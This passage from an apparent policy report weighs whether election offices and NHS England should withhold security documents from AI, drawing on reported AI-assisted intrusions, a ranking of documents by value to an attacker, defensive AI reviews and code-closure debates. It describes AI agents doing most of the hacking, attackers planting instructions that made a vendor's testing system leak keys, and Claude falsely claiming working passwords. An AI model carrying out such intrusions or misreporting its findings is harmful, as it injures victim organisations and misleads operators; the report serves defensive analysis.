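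Web access does not solve the problem by itself. Across all questions in the October analysis, the products cited about ten sources per answer on average, and many still got facts wrong. Local news outlets supplied 17% of the citations. An accurate news story can be out of date a month later if a court or legislature changes a deadline.

Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* advises developers to get answers from a live feed of official data, or to send users to state sources, because the election rules a model learned in training soon go out of date. Democracy Works provides such a feed, so it stands to benefit from this advice, but the reasoning is sound. An election office can help by keeping its public pages current and letting AI services read them. Blocking those services would make chatbots rely more on older or second-hand accounts.

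The chatbot test did not compare answers before and after an office improved its pages, so it does not show how many errors better pages would prevent. Spanish speakers might benefit most, because the chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so some offices may need to translate their pages first.

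Publishing procedures also helps election offices manage records requests. Conspiracy theorists had already swamped offices with requests for years when States United's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* warned officials to prepare for large numbers of AI-written ones. It suggests posting some information in advance and using authentication tools to screen out bots, though people could still send requests drafted by a chatbot. It is unclear how many AI-written requests offices now receive, but a rushed clerk is more likely to send the wrong file by mistake.

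### A ranking by likely value to an attacker

This ranking assumes a remote attacker who wants to disrupt a county election office. The entire order is a judgement, because no experiment has compared these materials.

| Rank | Material | What it mainly offers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passwords and other credentials | Immediate access | Thieves in recorded breaches looked for them first |
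| 2 | Network diagram | A route to important machines | Judgement; related tests cover descriptions of flaws |
| 3 | Security plan, including alarms and responses | Ways to avoid detection | Mostly judgement; one small trial with decoys |
| 4 | Continuity plan, including fallback sites and recovery order | More damage after a break-in | Judgement |
| 5 | Staff contacts and current projects | More convincing emails | A survey found 11 points more stated clicks |
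| 6 | Custody schedule before an election | A time and place to interfere | Judgement |
| 7 | Public manuals, equipment tests and audits | Background knowledge | Judgement; the attacker can already get them |

The second and third places could swap as models get better at working out a network's layout on their own. A custody schedule would rank much higher if the attacker lived nearby. An office should also rank a file by its contents rather than its title, because a continuity plan with an emergency administrator password in its appendix belongs in the first row.

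## What information did attackers use in recorded AI-assisted attacks?

In the recorded cases, attackers mostly started with information visible from the internet and stolen or guessed passwords. Their AI worked out much of the network's layout after they got in. None of the published accounts describes an attacker using a document the victim had given to an AI service, although investigators could easily miss this.

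### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal files and threaten to publish them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords inside the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data.

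The criminal picked victims opportunistically, using internet scans and public sources. Anthropic later added that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, which let staff reach an office network from outside. Neither account suggests that the criminal had or needed a diagram of any victim's network.

Claude read the victims' stolen financial files to work out how much ransom to demand, generally $75,000 to $500,000, and the ransom notes quoted the victims' own figures. This supports the idea that a document can increase the damage from an attack without helping anyone break in, though these were financial records, not continuity plans.

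The second campaign was espionage, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

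In one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the victim's entire network by itself and picked out the databases worth searching. In an example Anthropic gives, the AI went from its first scan to exploring the inside of a network in one to four hours, with two to ten minutes of human review. A leaked network diagram could have saved only part of that time, and the group got into these networks without one. Anthropic doesn't explain why the other attempts failed, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would have succeeded with a diagram.

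Claude also made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. An accurate internal document would make that checking easier, so leaked documents may be more useful to someone who depends on an unreliable AI than to an expert who can already tell good findings from bad.

### Mexican public bodies and a water utility

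Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against Mexican public bodies. Gambit, a security company that recovered the attacker's materials, counted nine breached agencies and 195 million stolen identities and tax records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments among the victims.

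Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, from a second security company, reached similar conclusions using conversations between the attacker and the AI, found on the attacker's own exposed server. They cover six government bodies compromised in nine days. Before the break-ins, the AI could look up the victims' internet-facing machines in one public search service and known software flaws in another. Afterwards, it read configuration files, program code and logs, and extracted internal addresses, usernames and passwords. Trend Micro notes that people used to do this slowly by hand and that AI now does it almost immediately.

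Accounts differ on how much the AI helped the attacker break in. Trend Micro says it helped from the first break-in onwards. CovertSwarm, another security company, thinks the attacker already had access before the AI took over. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit found that the attacker had breached several of the victims manually. All three could be right about different victims. The disagreement matters because anything the attacker knew before turning to the AI might never appear in the AI's records.

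The attack stopped at some victims because the AI could find no way to move further into a well-configured network. A network diagram might have helped if the AI had overlooked a route, but otherwise it would only have confirmed that there was none.

Dragos separately investigated one victim, the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to gather information about it. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and gave the model no background on it. Within hours, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems and identified it as an important target.

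Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in with a list of default passwords and ones specific to the victim. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment controlling the water. The attacker lacked the right password, but hiding the utility's network diagram would have achieved little, since Claude found the server without one.

This is the best recorded evidence that an AI can replace a diagram, and it concerns the kind of site where CISA and its partners most want diagrams kept private. But it comes from only one utility, where the server had a web page that revealed what it was. Claude might have had more trouble with equipment that was harder to identify.

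### Firewalls in more than 55 countries

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or very small group who broke into more than 600 firewalls between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the firewalls. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check.

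The attacker knew nothing particular about these organisations beforehand, and got the inside information from their firewalls' configuration files. These contained passwords, the network layout and the rules on what traffic could pass. The attacker used AI-written programs to sort the files, then used the stolen passwords to enter the networks behind the firewalls. Keeping the configuration files out of chatbots would not have prevented their theft.

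In one case reported by AWS, the attacker gave a commercial AI service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including addresses, machine names and working passwords. The attacker wanted a plan for reaching other systems that the existing tools could not get into. This is the closest any recorded case comes to testing what an attacker's AI can do with a network diagram, but AWS doesn't report whether the plan worked.

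The attacker's notes on other attempts suggest that a map of a target's systems is of limited use against good defences. They record repeated failures where owners had installed updates or closed off services, and they describe one victim's main targets as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier organisation. AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium, and a more capable person or a newer model might have made better use of the same information.

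The attacker also targeted the victims' backup servers, apparently to prepare for ransomware, and found them without needing a continuity plan. Similarly, in a political campaign in the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist using Claude tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring back the infection. Access to a plan that names the backup site may therefore add less damage than the earlier calculation assumed, at least when the backup is on the same network.

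### Stolen keys and tokens in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters, began most of its intrusions with stolen credentials. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. This member broke into most of the confirmed victims' systems with such keys and with tokens stolen from developers.

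In one case, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Those customers could not have protected the data the provider held by guarding their own documents.

If the programmers had kept the keys out of the apps, this attacker would have lost the main way in. This supports withholding credentials from anything public, but it gives little evidence on whether to withhold diagrams or plans, which the attackers apparently didn't look for.

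One affiliate also appears to have prepared attacks on particular targets by collecting bug-bounty reports, in which researchers describe flaws to companies in return for payment. In controlled tests, such reports greatly increased the number of flaws that models could exploit. Anthropic doesn't say whether the affiliate's reports were public or whether any led to a break-in.

A different group planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated testing system reveal its credentials, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The group then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. This is the clearest recorded case of attackers taking secrets from an AI system, and the vendor would have lost less if the system hadn't had access to those keys.

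### Cheaper and faster attacks

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while a researcher watched for about two weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. At that cost and speed, the hacker probably did not obtain private documents about each company first.

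Less skilled attackers can also reach several victims. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a beginner breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. In September, *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described an agent that scanned a Spanish company for weaknesses and then got into its files. An attacker who starts by scanning is usually looking for facts that a leaked vulnerability list would have supplied.

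Several reports describe similar speeds. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a break-in investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the FBI warned in November of an autonomous tool that gets into networks in under three hours. A diagram could save an attacker little time in break-ins this fast.

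The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, differs from the other cases because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a security evaluation.

### Where the attackers' knowledge came from

The table compares the six main campaigns on the same questions. The last column gives a judgement about whether the victims could have stopped the attack by keeping more information private.

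| Campaign | Reported by | Known before entry | Learned after entry | Would more secrecy have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Anthropic | Exposed systems, compromised VPNs | Passwords, finances, personal records | Probably not |
| Espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | Exposed services | Network map, passwords, databases | Probably not |
| Mexican public bodies, 2025–26 | Gambit, Trend Micro, Dragos | Exposed servers and known flaws; unclear for some victims | Configuration files, passwords, a link to industrial systems | Probably not |
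| Firewalls, 2026 | AWS | Exposed login pages, common passwords | Configuration files, network layout | No, but strong passwords would have |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Anthropic | Keys in published apps, stolen tokens | Customer data, more keys | Often yes, if it covered the keys |
| AI companies, 2026 | Anthropic | Weaknesses in AI vendors' systems | Keys to AI services | Partly, if it covered the keys |

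Attackers used public information in every campaign, mostly about products or exposed machines. As Aitel argued, they can also take their time studying a product. One Chinese-speaking group had Claude examine copies of security products around the clock, and it found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Customers of those products could not have prevented this by hiding their own files.

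Credentials mattered in all six campaigns, either for getting in or for going further once inside, which fits their first place in the earlier ranking of materials. Facts that attackers found after getting in came next, and included almost everything a network diagram or equipment list would have contained.

Leaked internal documents are the rarest source. No attacker in the table is known to have started with the victim's diagram, continuity plan or security procedures. The closest case in Anthropic's later report is a Russian espionage operation that broke into companies running hotel Wi-Fi. It combined stolen guest records with data from the guests' own devices to choose further targets, including Ukrainian officials and drone makers. This was inside information, but the hotel systems held it, and the people it exposed had no say in how well it was protected.

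The cases show that being small, obscure or oddly configured no longer protects an organisation with an exposed weakness. They don't test whether hiding a document helps an organisation that has fixed its obvious weaknesses, since most victims had left one exposed. Anthropic argues that AI can quickly make sense of unusual systems and concludes that security through obscurity "is no longer viable", which is a broader claim than the cases support.

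*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network, the step where a network diagram should help most.

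That share may grow. In the second half of the year, attackers used Claude more for tasks such as finding accounts inside a network, and somewhat less for phishing and building tools. The study counts what people asked the model to do and doesn't record what they already knew about their targets, so it can't show how many had inside information.

### Which attacks get reported

An AI company sees only the misuse of its own models, and an attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer would leave no record with any AI company. Claude appears in at least five of the six campaigns in the table, but this doesn't show that attackers prefer Claude. Anthropic wrote four of the reports, and it publishes unusually detailed ones. Anthropic also says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, not because they were typical.

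Outsiders can't easily check such reports. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. That account included none of the technical traces others would need to confirm it. The Mexican case is stronger evidence because several companies examined the attacker's files and agreed on much of what happened.

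Companies that sell security products have more reason to describe the alarms an attack should have set off than to find out whether, for example, a diagram had leaked two years earlier. Trend Micro and Unit 42 both use their reports to promote products that they say block these attacks. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that operators need monitoring. That conclusion may well be right, and Trend Micro also recommends ordinary measures such as prompt updates.

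Victims are best placed to know which of their documents had leaked, but they disclose little. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breaches, according to SC Media. An organisation that admits an attack may still not disclose how it happened, because it may face lawsuits or the weakness may still exist.

The published cases probably understate how often attackers use inside information, because careless attackers are easier to catch. AWS and Trend Micro both found their evidence on servers that the attackers had left open. Unit 42 learned about two more Latin American campaigns in much the same way, including one against water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. A patient attacker who researches one target for months is more likely to seek out internal documents and less likely to leave them on an open server. Salt Typhoon is this kind of attacker, though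 there is no record of it using AI.

### Documents that victims had given to an AI service

Investigators did not report that an attacker used a document taken from a victim's AI service in any of the six campaigns. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole victims' keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks. Anthropic says attackers can sell such keys, use them to get free computing power, and make their activity appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic doesn't mention attackers reading the owner's prompts. The Binance thieves used their victim's AI tool to reach more systems.

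In one fraud, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. An employee who pasted a firewall configuration into that service would have given it to the criminals. Anthropic reports that they sold the logins, but doesn't indicate that they searched the requests for useful information.

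This lack of cases is weak evidence that such documents are safe. Six cases are too few to rule out much, even if they were a random sample, which they aren't. If 39% of all AI-assisted attacks used a document from an AI service, six random cases would still include none of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

Investigators would also have to recognise what had happened. An attacker's files may include a network diagram without showing whether it came from an email account, a contractor or a chatbot. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that investigators could trace a document back to an AI service only one time in five. Even if every attack had used such a document, six investigations would find no examples about a quarter of the time:

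(1 − 0.2)⁶ ≈ 0.26

Organisations could make these leaks easier to trace by adapting the method Dragos used with fake credentials. Before giving a diagram to an AI service, an office could add a fictitious machine to it, with a different name for each service. If an intruder later searched the network for that name, the office would know which copy had leaked. This would take very little effort, and even a few offices doing it would produce evidence that no incident report now contains.

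## What do defenders lose by keeping AI away from their security information?

Defenders mainly lose a cheap way to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. The evidence for this benefit is strong for source code, weaker for the settings of working systems, and almost nonexistent for network diagrams and continuity plans.

### The UK government pilot

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* gives the best evidence from public bodies. The centre, a partnership between Britain's NCSC and its technology ministry, held weekly in-person sessions in which government teams used frontier models, the most capable at the time, to scan code the government had already published. The work covered nine organisations.

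In a month the participants made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model fees, or about £32 per finding. The critical ones could have let an outsider bypass a login, read data or run code on government systems. Staff already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place, but other findings were new. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

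The teams chose their own methods. One passed each project through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check every line of the result. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models investigate the output, including whether an attacker could exploit several small flaws together. The centre concluded that this kind of structure mattered more than the choice of model.

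The centre does not say how many findings were critical, or how many the ordinary tools would have caught without AI. The £13,000 also leaves out staff time. At a hypothetical one hour and £50 per finding, checking would have cost about £20,000, more than the models did.

Officials had already reviewed the code before publishing it, so the teams could give it to model providers with minimal extra review. Closed code would have needed that review first, which is also relevant to NHS England's decision to hide its code. The pilot therefore involved almost no secrets, so it can't show whether the benefit of scanning private material would outweigh the risk of a leak. The centre has announced a second phase that will include closed-source systems.

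### AISI's test on its own systems

AISI has already tried this on private material. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which AISI staff used several models to attack a test copy of AISI's research platform, which held no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's files.

| Method | What it found | Demand on staff |
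|---|---|---|
| A model reads the private source code | The most reports of serious flaws, many of them overstated | Easy to start, but took the most time overall |
| An agent explores the test copy by itself | A five-step route to other users' data | More work to set up |
| A security researcher directs a model | The same five-step route | A person approves every action |

One model found the five-step route for under £150, and model fees for the whole project were less than £1,000. AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed the route. In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agent did, while a more advanced one detected some of its behaviour.

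This is the closest published evidence on AI review of a network diagram. AISI defines its platform's cloud systems in code, so the source code would have contained much of what a diagram shows. But reading the code produced the most false alarms, and both methods that found the hidden route involved acting on a running system. A county that uploads a diagram and asks a chatbot for weak points would be doing something closer to reading the code.

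### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

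Anthropic compiled these totals and has an interest in presenting its model as useful, but some of the evidence comes from others. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had reported as serious in open-source projects. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were of high or critical severity, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they were.

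Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a county election office would affect far fewer. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools like the project's, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations.

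GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) describes a separate offer for smaller public bodies, a group for states and other government agencies capped at 100 members. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so most could not have joined. This matters less now that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, performs about as well as Mythos 5 on some of AISI's ranges.

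A county benefits from Glasswing even if it shares nothing. If the maker of its firewall finds a flaw through Glasswing and issues an update, the county only has to install it. The county loses none of that protection under a rule that keeps its diagram away from AI.

### Proofs for open-source libraries

AI can also help defenders show that certain flaws are absent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

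Developers often look for crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, a method called fuzzing. Fuzzing can't test every possible input, since there are 2^512,000,000 possible files of 64 megabytes alone, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs built from these libraries would finish without a crash, memory error or failed check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof. The project took a few weeks, whereas such work used to take experts years.

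The proofs apply to a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, which few office machines have, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug. Keles (2026) is optimistic about such proofs but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

The libraries were already public, so the project provides little evidence about the risk of sharing secrets. It is relevant because it moves software closer to what Kerckhoffs wanted from a cipher, a design that an enemy can study without gaining much. No comparable proof exists for a county's whole network, which includes people, passwords and old equipment.

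### Why defenders need more context

Defenders have to close as many ways in as possible, because an attacker needs only one. An attacker can also test an idea by trying it. An election office can't safely let an AI agent attack its voter registration server in the weeks before an election, so it may have to give the agent documents about the server instead.

Context also helps a model dismiss false alarms. In the UK pilot, one agent downgraded a finding after learning that there was a backup mechanism. AISI's engineers rejected reports about their own deliberate choices and about flaws that other parts of the system already guarded against. An outsider only needs to know whether a setting can be exploited, not why it exists.

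Suppose a network has ten weaknesses, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. The office fixes everything its own review finds. The chance that the attacker still finds at least one weakness is:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × share the review missed)¹⁰

| Office's review | Share of weaknesses found | Attacker's chance of finding one that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% |
| AI without internal documents | 50% | 94% |
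| AI with internal documents | 90% | 40% |

If the documents leak and the attacker's chance of finding each weakness also rises to 90%, the last figure becomes 61%, still well below 94%. In this example, the office does better by sharing its documents even if a leak is certain.

The result depends on invented numbers, especially the jump from 50% to 90%, which nobody has measured. The calculation also treats the attacker's search as independent of the office's. But both might use similar models and find the same weaknesses first, which would make the review without documents more valuable than the table shows.

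### Small organisations

Small utilities and county offices may gain the most from AI security reviews, because many have never had a specialist look for weaknesses. A large bank already pays people to attack its network, so an AI review supplements their work. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, described the models as "democratizing" trial attacks within the UK government. The models had found flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to discover.

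The weaknesses that attackers exploit in such places are often simple, like the exposed login pages in the 2026 firewall attacks. A model that read a firewall's settings could have identified an exposed page, but so could an external scan, which requires no secret documents.

But small offices are also poorly equipped to use a model's findings. The UK centre found that the best results still depended heavily on human expertise, and AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort real flaws from false alarms. An office with one part-time technician has nobody to do this. A state agency or a shared contractor could run reviews for many counties, but it would then hold all their diagrams and become a more attractive target.

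### Staff who use AI anyway

A ban is certain to lose defenders these benefits, but how much it reduces leaks depends on whether staff obey it. Surveys suggest many don't. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking their employer's rules on it, for example by putting sensitive company information into free public tools.

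The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because someone who brings their own tool may work for an employer that has no rule against it, and Microsoft sells the approved alternative. The second comes from asking people directly about broken rules, but they may under-report what they did, and the survey covers all kinds of company information. Neither figure compares employers that ban AI with similar employers that don't, so we can't tell from them how much a ban reduces such behaviour, and a ban that half the staff obey might still halve the number of leaks.

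They do show that an office can't assume a policy will keep its diagram out of AI tools. The employee most likely to ignore the rule may be one with a pressing problem and no approved tool, and that person will probably use a personal account, the least protected option. The office then bears the risk of a leak, and the employee may hide anything useful the chatbot found to avoid admitting they broke the rule. An approved tool with business terms gives staff less reason to use personal accounts.

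### From findings to fixes

A security review helps only if someone acts on its findings. If the office in the earlier example fixed only a fifth of the weaknesses found by a review with internal documents, the attacker's chance of finding a remaining weakness would again be above 99%, even without a leak.

The gap can be large in open-source software. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found there since November 2025.

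| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. The true share may be higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

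Organisations that own the code can move faster. Business customers used one of Anthropic's scanning products to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, and the UK pilot's participants fixed all their critical ones. A county can change its own firewall rules in an afternoon, but it has to wait for a vendor to fix the firewall's software.

A small office also has to install the repairs. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the NCSC told all organisations to prepare for a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Offices that can't install everything at once should start with machines exposed to the internet. Sharing an equipment list with a model would help it work out which updates matter to a particular office, and could save a small team a lot of time.

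False alarms use up the same scarce hours. Financial firms have told Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, that without human expertise, among other things, models can produce many findings that are hard to check, rank or act on. Cloudflare, by contrast, considered Mythos Preview's false alarm rate better than human testers'. But Cloudflare has a large security team that can direct the model well, so a county office's experience is likely to be closer to the financial firms'.

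A review also produces a list of unfixed flaws, which must itself be kept secret. If the office can't fix them soon, the list may stay in a chat history for months.

### Diagrams and continuity plans

Nearly all the results so far concern source code, which suits AI unusually well. It is complete, models have trained on vast amounts of it, and a tester can often run the program to confirm a flaw. A network diagram, by contrast, may be years out of date, and a chatbot given only the diagram can't check whether a firewall blocks the traffic it appears to block.

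The main evidence that AI helps with diagrams is practitioners' opinion that Huang and colleagues' tool was useful, not a count of attacks prevented. For continuity plans, there isn't even opinion evidence. A model could plausibly notice that a plan lists a manager who has left, but none of the trials measured anything similar.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by planting known mistakes in invented diagrams and plans, then counting how many a model finds and how many false ones it reports. Until someone does, the size of the benefit an office gives up by withholding its continuity plan is unknown, and it could be close to nothing.

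### Models on the office's own computers

An office could run an open-weight model itself and keep some of the benefit without sending anything to a provider. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when the task is well structured. Every model that AISI tried on its own platform found something worth fixing. Neither organisation describes testing a model on an ordinary office computer.

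Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview found 271 in a version released soon afterwards. An organisation that relied on an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 in some of AISI's tests, might have missed most of what Mythos Preview found.

The two results are compatible if the choice of model matters most on software that experts have already searched thoroughly for flaws. Mozilla's engineers had been removing Firefox's easier flaws for two decades. A county network that nobody has reviewed probably has many easy flaws, such as an exposed login page or an old account with too many permissions, and a weaker model may well find them.

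Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up:

1 trillion × 4 bits = 500 gigabytes

Few offices have a machine with that much suitable memory, and the $6,950 computer on Dragos's list could only run a smaller model. The office also needs someone to install the model and keep it secure. New Zealand's NCSC notes that organisations that write their own code are starting to scan it with AI, but those organisations employ programmers.

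A local model makes the most sense for a small amount of very sensitive material, such as firewall settings or a list of unfixed flaws. The office could still use a commercial service for material already public, including the code and manuals that the UK pilot and others used to get their results at little risk.

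## Was NHS England right to hide its source code from AI?

NHS England was probably wrong to hide so much code for so long. It could have defended closing its riskiest code for a few weeks while staff checked it. Instead it made closure the default, and by late November 2026 it had shown no sign of reversing the policy. There is no public evidence that the closures stopped an attack or made one easier.

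NHS England, the public body that leads the health service in England, writes some of its own software. Developers keep code in repositories, online folders that hold a program's files and their earlier versions. According to *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026), since 2017 UK public bodies have generally had to publish the code they write, to save money and let outsiders improve it. NHS England put its repositories on GitHub, a website where anyone could read and reuse them.

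### Guidance note SDLC-8

On 29 April 2026, NHS England told its staff in a guidance note, SDLC-8, to make every repository private by default. A repository could stay public only if there was "an explicit and exceptional need" and the Engineering Board approved. Teams had one week to ask for an exemption, and the remaining public repositories were to become private on 11 May.

Terence Eden, who used to run open technology at NHSX, a former health service technology unit, received a leaked copy of the text and published it in full in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026). Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) and The Register's *NHS to close-source GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* quote the same wording from copies their reporters saw.

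A warning from outside NHS England seems to have prompted the note. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and used it to find vulnerabilities in open-source software that the NHS uses. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, reported them to NHS England, according to the trade journal HSJ (2026). He said the flaws could seriously affect public NHS services but were "not unique to the NHS". If they were in components that many organisations share, hiding the NHS's own code would not hide them, but only make it harder to see which NHS services use those components.

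NHS England may have had doubts about open code before Mythos existed, and AI may have given it a new reason to act on them. It took its open-source policy pages off its websites in December 2025 and called this a routine clean-up. But Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* cites a source who blamed security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain open code.

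By 17 May, counts of the repositories NHS England had closed ranged from nearly 200 to over 850, according to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article by Sal Kimmich and Simon John for the Open Source Security Foundation. An independent catalogue of public-sector code lists 1,287 repositories on its *NHS England* page, 371 of them active. If 1,287 is close to the original total, NHS England had closed roughly between a sixth and two thirds of its repositories.

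### The case for closing the code

NHS England argued in SDLC-8 that public repositories could reveal configuration details and design decisions as well as code. It cited models, such as Mythos, that can take in code on a large scale and reason about it. This applies the aggregation argument to code. For example, one repository might show how a service checks passwords, and another which database it uses.

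NHS England also described the closure as temporary. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that it was restricting access while it assessed the impact of AI, and would still publish code "where there is a clear need". Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, called this "a sensible temporary step", but he also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

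The timing partly supports Abed's view. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and open-weight models were several months behind. NHS England could therefore expect a few months before ordinary criminals had a similar model. It could have used that time to scan its code and fix the worst flaws. The British government's pilot suggests this would have been affordable.

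There is no public record of NHS England using the time this way, though it may have done so privately. Kimmich and John found no published threat model (a description of who might attack, how, and what they would gain). By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched one of the Mythos models on some tests, so the few months when a pause was most useful have probably passed.

### Copies that already existed

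Critics' simplest objection is that NHS England acted too late, because other people already had the code. Eden helped ensure that every NHS repository was backed up, and the software licences allow people to republish the copies. According to *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026), a developer known as Jonty keeps a public list and copies of the repositories that UK government bodies have withdrawn.

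This objection is very strong for code published before May. An attacker can download the archive and run a model over it, and the list shows which repositories the government removed. NHS England closed code by default, so attackers can learn little from the list about which repositories are sensitive. But if a body closed only its ten most sensitive repositories, the list would point attackers to them.

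The objection is weaker for newer code. An archived copy goes out of date as developers rewrite the program, and it contains none of the flaws they have added since. Closing a repository also hides later fixes, and in the CyberGym tests, seeing the developers' fix raised an agent's success much more than a short description of the flaw did. So closing the code gives more protection as time passes, provided that the NHS installs its fixes promptly and the running service comes to differ substantially from the old copy.

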